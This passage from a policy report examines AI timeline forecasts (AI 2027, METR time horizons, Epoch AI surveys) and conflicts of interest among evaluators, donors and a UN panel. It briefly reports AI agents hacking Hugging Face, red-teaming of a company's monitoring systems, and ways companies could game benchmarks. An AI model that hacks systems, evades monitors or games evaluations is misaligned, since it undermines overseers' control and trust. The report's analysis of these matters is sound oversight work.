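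Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are not directly related to what AI can do in the real world. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, the boost that AI gave to software research, the most important quantity in the scenario, was only 17% of what it had predicted. In reply, the project's side pointed to revenue, which had by then overtaken the scenario's figure. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

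Outside graders reduce the risk that forecasters will judge their own predictions too generously. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. The scorecard found three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four either open or too early to grade, and it stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. The essay gave no rule for deciding the outcomes, so the grader wrote one before the evidence came in. Officials can do the same with any scenario they plan to use.

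### Revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the dates changed only slightly, but the project changed its method a great deal. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that METR's time horizons had been a weak basis for predicting the automated coder, since it is unclear what horizon, if any, would correspond to one. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

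The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, a level five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February the group had graded a closely related measure as well behind the scenario. All of the update's authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI, will likely arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

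A forecaster who never changes a probability is ignoring evidence. Revision is a sign of honesty when the forecaster names the evidence, keeps the old forecast public and accepts its score. The November update did well by that standard. It named METR's report as the biggest influence and admitted that even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. It also listed possible reasons for the mistake, without settling on one. Some evidence suggests that revision also improves accuracy. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was far too low before OpenAI announced a strong result from its o3 model in December 2024, and only slightly too high afterwards.

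A surprise that large should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose an official was 90% sure that the August model was sound, and that a better model would have given the November speed-up a 40% chance. By Bayes' rule, the official should now be only about 47% sure:

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.036 / 0.076 ≈ 0.47

The 90% and 40% are invented, but the direction doesn't depend on them. One of the group's November methods kept the old model, discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, and gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. That method assumes the model was sound and the world took an unlikely path. The group's simpler extrapolations, which don't need that assumption, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. An official should give those dates more weight, while remembering that most of the new evidence came from one METR report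 and that Anthropic redacted the most informative evidence in it.

A revised forecast can't be tested if the newest version erases the older ones. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance for the first nine months of a year and 70% for the last three, and it happens in December, the final forecast alone gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. The average score over the whole year is about 0.50, which is much closer to the accuracy an official relying on the forecaster in the spring would have got.

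Changing the event a forecast predicts has the same effect as erasing the forecast. The AI Futures Project's headline dates have referred at different times to a superhuman coder, an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher, so anyone comparing the dates has to check that they describe the same event. The November forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", while the group urges companies and governments to slow down. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and companies have slowed a little, the group and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether that condition was met. Publishing a definition of "substantial" now would keep the forecast scorable.

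Ranges of forecasts cause a smaller problem. If AI does not beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, a forecaster who said 35% will get a Brier score of 0.12 and one who said 65% will get 0.42. An official should therefore write down whose number the briefing used.

### The argument against probabilities of catastrophe

The scored forecasts mostly concern benchmarks, revenue and other outcomes within a few years. Some forecasters also estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In July 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not use these numbers. They reasoned that a government owes people good reasons when it restricts their freedom. A probability could supply such a reason if it came from a record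 of similar cases, a well-tested theory or a forecaster with proven skill at that kind of question. They found none of these for AI catastrophe and concluded that the estimates are guesses expressed as numbers.

Few would dispute that governments must justify restrictions, but how strong the reasons must be depends on the restriction. Banning a type of model needs a much stronger case than requiring companies to report accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is large or negligible, so the disagreement is over expensive measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is large.

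Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have data on millions of them, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Defenders of the estimates suggest using comparisons instead. New technologies have rarely threatened humanity's survival, which suggests a low risk, but more capable species have often displaced less capable ones, which suggests a high one. Because the answer depends on which comparison is chosen, this reply supports Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the estimates.

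Theory is not a much better guide. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics they have tested for centuries. The nearest equivalent for AI is the kind of timeline model behind *AI 2027*, which has faults and predicts only when AI will have certain abilities, not whether the results will be disastrous. Some safety researchers did predict, from conceptual arguments, that AI models would pursue goals their developers didn't intend. That is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but nobody can derive a probability of disaster from it.

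Scores can test only the claim about skill, and on that claim the tournament supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Superforecasters gave much lower odds of an AI catastrophe than experts did and underestimated AI progress by more, but the lack of correlation gives no reason to trust one group's odds over the other's. Questions that resolve in 2030 will provide a better test.

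Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1% on each of 100 unrelated questions, and none of the events happens. The chance of that result is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is, so the 100 outcomes favour the second by only about 2.5 to 1. Forecasts of a catastrophe that would prevent anyone from scoring them can never be usefully scored.

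Defenders can point to evidence that collective forecasts are reliable in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, where officials most need accuracy. The platforms' ordinary questions are also not much like the ones policymakers have to ask, such as how a new law would change the risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this holds for conditional ones.

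Even if all of this is right, the estimates may still be useful. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk entirely. If it costs 0.1% of what a catastrophe would destroy, it is worth taking on either estimate, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it costs 1%, it is worth taking only on the experts' estimate, so the two estimates don't settle the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the true figure may lie far below both medians, and nothing in the scored record rules that out.

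Their argument is therefore a strong objection to putting a single probability of extinction into a cost-benefit analysis. It is a much weaker objection to using a range of probabilities to see which decisions depend on the risk, and it hardly applies to a forecast of METR's next time horizon, which officials can check within months.

### Reputation and the famous hit

Nobody appears to have studied how officials choose between forecasters when they have no scores. The experiments on think tanks suggest they will rely on the source's name. Forecasters and their supporters also advertise reputations more often than scores. For example, *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it, before any measure of its authors' overall accuracy.

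Supporters most often point to Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* as a success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* observed that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since, and that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after it appeared. The post also introduced Lifland as a superforecaster ranked first on RAND's forecasting initiative. That ranking comes from scored questions, but it can't show how well the skill carries over to a story about superintelligence.

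One famous successful forecast is weak evidence if people pick it out after the fact. If 100 writers each publish a bold vision of the future with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about five will look good, and readers will hear about those five. Kokotajlo's essay deserves more credit because it made many specific claims. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves as they reason, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. But many of its claims depended on fast progress in language models, so they were likely to succeed or fail together and are weaker evidence than the same number of independent predictions.

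Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was also accurate on a narrower range of subjects than its reputation suggests. Nardo (2026) reviewed its record in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and found that the technical forecasts held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo worries that politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that the methods behind the technical successes, such as extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph, don't work there. Kokotajlo has called *AI 2027* more speculative than the earlier essay, since its story turns to an intelligence explosion after about two years. The 2021 essay gives a legislator reasonable grounds to trust Kokotajlo on computing power, but little reason to trust his forecasts of how Congress or Beijing will react.

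News reports can replace a forecaster's individual reputation with that of unnamed "experts". On 19 November 2026 the military news site Defense One ran a story by Croxton (2026) with a headline that began *'I was seriously wrong'* and continued "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". A defence official who read only the headline would have learned that some experts had admitted a mistake and had a new date. To judge the new date, the official would need the experts' names, their old forecast and the probability they had given it.

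## Funders, personal ties and conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias a researcher's judgement, whether or not it has. Critics of the forecasting groups use the phrase for four separate things: who paid for the work, who gains if people believe it, who is close to whom, and who decides what the public sees. Anthropic, for example, paid METR nothing for its October assessment but redacted much of the evidence, whereas a foundation may pay for all of the work and see the results only when everyone else does.

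Each kind of tie calls for a different check. If one donor pays for most of a group's work, an official can look for a source with a different funder. If someone gains from a finding, the official can ask which direction of error would benefit them. Friendships and marriages matter most when outsiders can't reproduce the work. If a company controls publication, the official needs to know what it removed.

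### Who pays the groups

Epoch AI gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient Giving, but it has become more open about smaller gifts. It has lowered the cut-off for its list of donations from $100,000 to $70,000.

Epoch AI also sells its services to clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the investment firm Bridgewater, the European AI Office and ARIA, a British research-funding agency. It lists the projects but not their prices, and may omit jobs worth less than $30,000, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its income comes from AI companies. In 2026 it worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European AI Office, which enforces rules on both companies. The AI Office should ask which Epoch AI staff work for which client.

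In 2022, Coefficient Giving granted the Forecasting Research Institute about $6.3 million over three years. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors. It refuses money from the leading AI companies and donations that their employees make or direct. It describes its free use of the companies' models as significant but does not give a value. According to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), METR sorts information about its funding and its relations with AI companies into six levels of confidentiality, so its public account may be incomplete. Officials can't check the interests of the AI Futures Project's unnamed large donor.

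METR avoids a financial tie to AI companies by refusing their money, but it recruits from a small pool of people who know one another. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to assess increasingly complex arguments about the safety of new models and therefore needs people who might otherwise work at the companies. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies.

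Finding a source with a different donor can be difficult. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models. The companies did 68% of the evaluations themselves. Outside evaluators got a disproportionate share of their funding from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and some took money from the developers whose models they tested.

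### Donors with shares in AI companies

Several of the groups' donors have also invested in AI. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, worth $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports the AI Futures Project and METR. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors to Coefficient Giving. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another METR donor. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

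The current size of the stakes is much harder to establish. Anthropic announced the total it raised in 2021 but not each investor's share. A private American foundation must list its investments in its annual tax return, Form 990-PF, so any shares it owns will eventually appear there, but shares that a donor owns personally or through a private company will not. A company that lists on an American stock exchange must name the holders of more than 5% of its shares, but an early investor could own billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic and still be below that threshold. An official should treat any figure for a donor's stake as a guess unless it comes from a filing.

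Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), a social scientist and critic of the evaluation groups, expects this to be offered as a defence and replies that placing a charity between evaluators and companies may not remove the influence. Giving the shares away stops the donor from getting richer if Anthropic does well, but the amount the charity can grant then depends on Anthropic's value. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

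*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares safety groups that depend on Anthropic wealth to an institute funded by the drug company whose drugs it evaluates. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work. In the same way, the safety groups may become less able to say that governments should constrain Anthropic.

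The comparison is weaker for forecasts than for drug trials, because it is unclear which forecast a shareholder would prefer. Expectations of fast progress make AI shares more valuable, but expectations of dangerous progress could lead to rules that make them less so. The AI Futures Project urges governments to slow the companies down, and shareholders don't usually fund that kind of advocacy. A donor might still shape the field without pressuring anyone, by funding only people whose conclusions the donor already finds sensible, though that concern is more about beliefs than money.

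If officials don't know which way a bias would run, they should give the figure less weight without adjusting it up or down. For example, a study might deserve a weight of 50% in the learning model used to interpret the think tank experiments, before accounting for its funder. If the funder's interests might make the variance of the study's error 50% larger, the weight falls to 1 / 2.5, or 40%, which is a modest discount compared with ignoring the study.

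### FrontierMath

OpenAI's interest in FrontierMath was much clearer. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without telling the public that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had scored above 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the funding the same day, according to All Global News' *AI Benchmarking Group Under Fire for OpenAI Funding Disclosure Delay*. In January a contractor using the name Meemi complained on the LessWrong forum that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

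Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark raised all the usual concerns about conflicts of interest except friendship. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, gained from a high score on it, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Its contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

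The survey forecasts for 2025 became much more accurate after the o3 announcement, but the forecasters were relying on a company's own result on a test it had paid for and seen.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used a more powerful version, more computing power or a different set of problems. Publishing the lower score could still embarrass a paying client, and it is the best evidence that OpenAI's money did not control Epoch AI's results.

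Epoch AI has admitted that it handled the disclosure badly. It concedes in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's exclusive access reduced confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models, and it promises to own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access and disclose funding without being asked. It still works for OpenAI, which commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, and its *Work with our experts* now advertises the benchmark as one OpenAI commissioned. Comparisons between OpenAI's models and a rival's on the original FrontierMath therefore deserve extra caution from officials, but Epoch AI's estimate of a Chinese data centre's power doesn't.

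### METR's ties to AI companies

In September 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives saw existing safety and benchmarking groups as too close to the top AI companies. The complaint about METR concerned its staff's personal and professional ties to them. METR had just investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

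METR answered that it takes no funding from the companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well placed to evaluate models.

The point about funding is relevant to METR's independence but doesn't answer a complaint about marriages and hiring. The point about timing answers it at least in part, because no investigator was judging a company while their spouse sat on its foundation's board. An official might still ask when OpenAI and Christiano began to discuss the seat. Christiano's connections also go back further, since he once worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

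METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names its three investigators, two from METR's staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Stan notes that Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. METR says that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

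Curi reports that the White House favours having the industry find ways to police itself. But if closeness to the companies disqualifies METR, it disqualifies the companies' own testers even more. An official who supports self-policing but rejects METR for being too close to the companies must have another objection to it, most likely its links to effective altruism.

#### Published measurements and company assessments

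One of METR's two jobs is publishing time horizons, and personal ties matter much less for this job than for the other. Fithian could recompute the time horizons without trusting anyone at METR, and a friendship would not have changed his calculations.

Companies can distort METR's time-horizon measurements without METR's help. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Each task therefore provided about 7% of the evidence in that range. METR had published the tasks' topics, so a company could improve its result by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. Adding tasks and keeping their topics secret would help prevent this, but strict rules on METR staff's personal relationships and hiring would not.

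METR also assesses companies from the inside. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and that nobody should consider it to have "audited" the models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

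Outsiders can't repeat METR's assessments, so they have to rely on METR, which itself depends on the companies for access. A company that dislikes an assessment can't cut METR's funding, but it can decline to invite METR back.

METR has criticised companies despite this. In May 2026, its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic kept out of that version. One critical review doesn't rule out a gentler tone elsewhere, but a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish it.

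The most troubling tie is in the October assessment of Anthropic, where one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, as METR disclosed. An official can treat this like any other disputed assumption and ask how large an error it would have to cause to change the conclusion. If METR's estimate of twice the historical rate were 30% too high, the true figure would be about 1.5 times the historical rate (2 / 1.3), which is still a clear acceleration.

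The same error would do more damage to the AI Futures Project's forecast, which builds on the assessment. The group got its 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI by taking 80% of METR's doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8. Starting from 1.5 instead of 2 gives about 1.4. The 30% figure is hypothetical, and one evaluator on a team would struggle to cause so large an error, but a finding that Anthropic has sped up would still hold with more bias than a forecast that depends on the exact rate.

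### The UN panel

Governments appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from a shortlist drawn up by the secretary-general. On 21 September 2026 the panel released its first brief, about the Hugging Face incident. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concludes that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. Four days after the brief's release, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published by the British news site Byline Times, reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest involving the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

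The panel was easy to criticise because it had published so little about its members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden had warned about this in July, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They noted that the panel named its funders: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on technology wealth. But it gave no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture.

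Other international bodies have managed experts' conflicts of interest for years. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps its forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. Governments set the IPCC's rules in a plenary of all member states. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and passed a vague resolution instead.

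Ties of this kind can be public but hard to see. The UN's *Panel Members* lists the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. A reader would have to look up LawZero's early donors, who included Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. The brief criticised OpenAI and raised doubts about how companies in general train AI agents, so it did not obviously benefit investors in those companies.

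The article by Tucker and colleagues ends with two disclosures worth copying. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has taken money from the Omidyar Network. Neither fact makes the argument wrong, but disclosing them lets readers quickly take them into account.

The UN panel passes on the forecasting groups' work. Tucker and colleagues complain that its preliminary report relied heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, including estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles. A government that trusts such an estimate because the UN published it is exposed to any bias from the panel's interests, as well as from the interests of whoever made the estimate.

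### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the standard covers access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal. METR contributed to the standard and publishes AEF-1 checklists with some of its assessments.

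*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, December 2026) describes loopholes in the standard. In one, an evaluator gives his company shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation group with money from their father's charity, and gets a job offer from the sister's company while he is assessing it. No question on the checklist would catch this.

| Tie | AEF-1 | Stricter rule elsewhere | Bak-Coleman's example |
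|---|---|---|---|
| Recent or future jobs | Asks only about staff who work for the company or its direct competitors during the evaluation | The journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months | The job talks with Anthropic, for which the checklist answer was "No" |
| Competitors | Bars control by the company under evaluation; a competitor's shares need only disclosure | American heart associations stop panellists with ties to a competing drug's maker from voting on the recommendations affected | Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025 |
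| Donors | Does not require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies | The AI panel's critics want funding amounts and conditions | The evaluators' billionaire donors |

Bak-Coleman's objection about jobs is the strongest. A checklist that records "No" for an evaluator in talks with the company gives a busy official the wrong impression, even though METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the assessment. The checklist also omitted that a researcher who worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had left OpenAI for METR. A question about jobs in the past four years and any pending offers would fix most of this. American accounting law is stricter still. A firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit as the firm's employee within the previous year.

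The objection about donors is harder to act on, because nearly every large donor to AI safety made money in technology, and barring their grantees would leave few evaluators outside AI companies and governments. Disclosure would be more realistic, and each donor could disclose once so that its grantees don't all have to.

AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which could cover most of Bak-Coleman's cases if evaluators read it broadly. METR has a good test they could use to do this. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the full details and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment", though the test is weakened by METR answering that question itself.

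AEF-1 applies to evaluations of companies, so it doesn't cover Epoch AI's datasets, *AI 2027* or a survey of experts. Knowing that a group follows the standard doesn't help an official identify the interests behind its forecasts.

### Witnesses in Congress

The House has its own disclosure rule for witnesses, the "Truth in Testimony" provision of House Rule XI. A witness who doesn't work for the government must submit a CV and disclose any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that were received in the past 36 months and relate to the hearing. The witness must also disclose any post as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

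The rule does not cover private gifts. A METR witness at a hearing on AI risk would probably have to report money from Britain's AI Security Institute, but not the much larger sums from American donors. An Epoch AI witness could leave out Coefficient Giving. A legislator relying on the form would see a small foreign grant but not the donor that provides nearly all the funding.

The rule also doesn't cover shareholdings or family ties. A witness on the OpenAI foundation's board would have to declare the seat, but a witness married to a board member would not have to declare the connection. The Senate has no equivalent rule for all its committees, and had none when Kokotajlo testified there in September. Congress could close the largest gap by adding a line to the House form for any private donor who supplied, say, more than a tenth of an organisation's income in the past three years, since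 the groups already publish most of this information.

### Company and university research

Officials who reject donor-funded research must rely on other sources, usually companies or universities. A 2017 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. AI companies stand to gain at least as directly from tests of their own models, so their research does worst when judged by the funder's financial interest.

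A tenured professor who loses a grant still has a job, whereas Epoch AI would have to shrink drastically if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it. But Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found in 2021 that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies. An official may be more impressed by a professor from Stanford or MIT than by METR, even though the professor may have closer financial ties to an AI company.

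Some proposals would change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would then depend on the industry as a whole rather than on a single company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds a separately governed administrator who would pay evaluators when they reach milestones and would never see their findings.

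Illinois's law SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes. The developer picks the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

A blind administrator would suit company assessments, which have a client and an end date. It would suit forecasting groups less well, because their donors give general support and read the groups' published work before deciding whether to renew their funding. Longer grants would help these groups more, because a group with five years of funding can publish a finding its donor dislikes and still have time to look for another donor.

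## Effective altruism and the charge of ideological capture

Critics who accuse the forecasting groups of ideological capture usually object more to the donors' beliefs than to their shares in AI companies. They claim that the groups' findings reflect the beliefs of effective altruists rather than the evidence, and some make the same claim about government offices that the movement's donors have helped to staff.

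Effective altruism began as an approach to charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities, according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Some effective altruists later adopted longtermism, the view that preventing disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics or runaway AI should come before more immediate causes. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone want to know when it might arrive, and the movement's donors began paying for forecasts.

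Most critics document who paid whom and leave the reader to supply the rest of the argument. The full argument is roughly that donors linked to effective altruism, who believe AI could cause a catastrophe, fund the forecasting groups, and that grants and jobs go mostly to people who share that belief, which tilts the findings towards alarm. The implied conclusion is that officials should discount the work, because they see only a chart or a dataset and have no way to spot the tilt.

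### How the charge reached government

The charge became prominent in Washington in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. Fellows worked for the defence, homeland security and state departments, the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Federal law lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

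Politico named no forecasting group, but a fellow who briefs a senator helps decide which research the senator hears about. A fellow who worries about catastrophe may mention METR's chart before a study of biased hiring software.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied choosing fellows for their beliefs. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also said it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Even without screening, a programme that advertises an interest in catastrophic risk will attract people who worry about it.

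Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, defended the fellowships as a remedy for Congress's shortage of technical staff and looked forward to the day they would be unnecessary. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Congress could meet that request and still keep the fellows' expertise.

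The House Science Committee's experience suggests that one fellow has limited influence. The committee had a Horizon fellow working on AI that October. Two months later, six of its members sent NIST their letter criticising AI safety research.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took a different approach in November 2024, when he wrote to the attorney general about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign organisation to disclose it. GovAI had lobbied policymakers, commented on federal proposals and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute, and draft guidance from NIST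 cited it several times.

Cruz's letter never mentions effective altruism or forecasts. He complained that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", citing its inclusion of unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. The critics in Politico's report had complained of nearly the opposite, that researchers in the effective altruism movement ignored social harms. Cruz could have made the more common charge of capture by effective altruism, since GovAI grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist research, and has received grants from Open Philanthropy. A GovAI spokesperson told FedScoop that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*).

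Cruz's legal reasoning could affect forecasting groups based abroad. The act exempts scholarly work, but Cruz cited Justice Department advice that a group loses the exemption if it engages in any political activity. On that reading, a foreign group that published forecasts and also lobbied on behalf of a foreign organisation would have to register, but one that only published data would not.

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the charge its best-known name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks claimed a network of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks relied on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had counted hundreds of organisations that warn about AI and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few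 donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy.

Sacks's main evidence that the money had shifted public opinion was a poll in which 83% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Differences in the two countries' press, politics or recent economic history could explain the gap. A better test would be whether American opinion soured after the money arrived, and soured most among people who had heard the donors' message. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers these donors emphasize.

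The charge returned in September 2026, when Trump's allies set out to make Anthropic's chief executive the face of AI "doomerism", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

### From the donors to the findings

The funding link is clear for Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute and weaker for METR, whose donors are more varied. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, objects that global health and development have received much more of the movement's money than AI has (eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). That is a fair reply to people who think the movement is only about AI, but Epoch AI still gets most of its income from one donor, however much that donor spends on global health.

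Nobody disputes the donors' concern about AI either. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science but also "poses some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. If so, the belief that AI is risky is too common to identify a movement, and the charge must be that the groups hold it more strongly than the evidence warrants.

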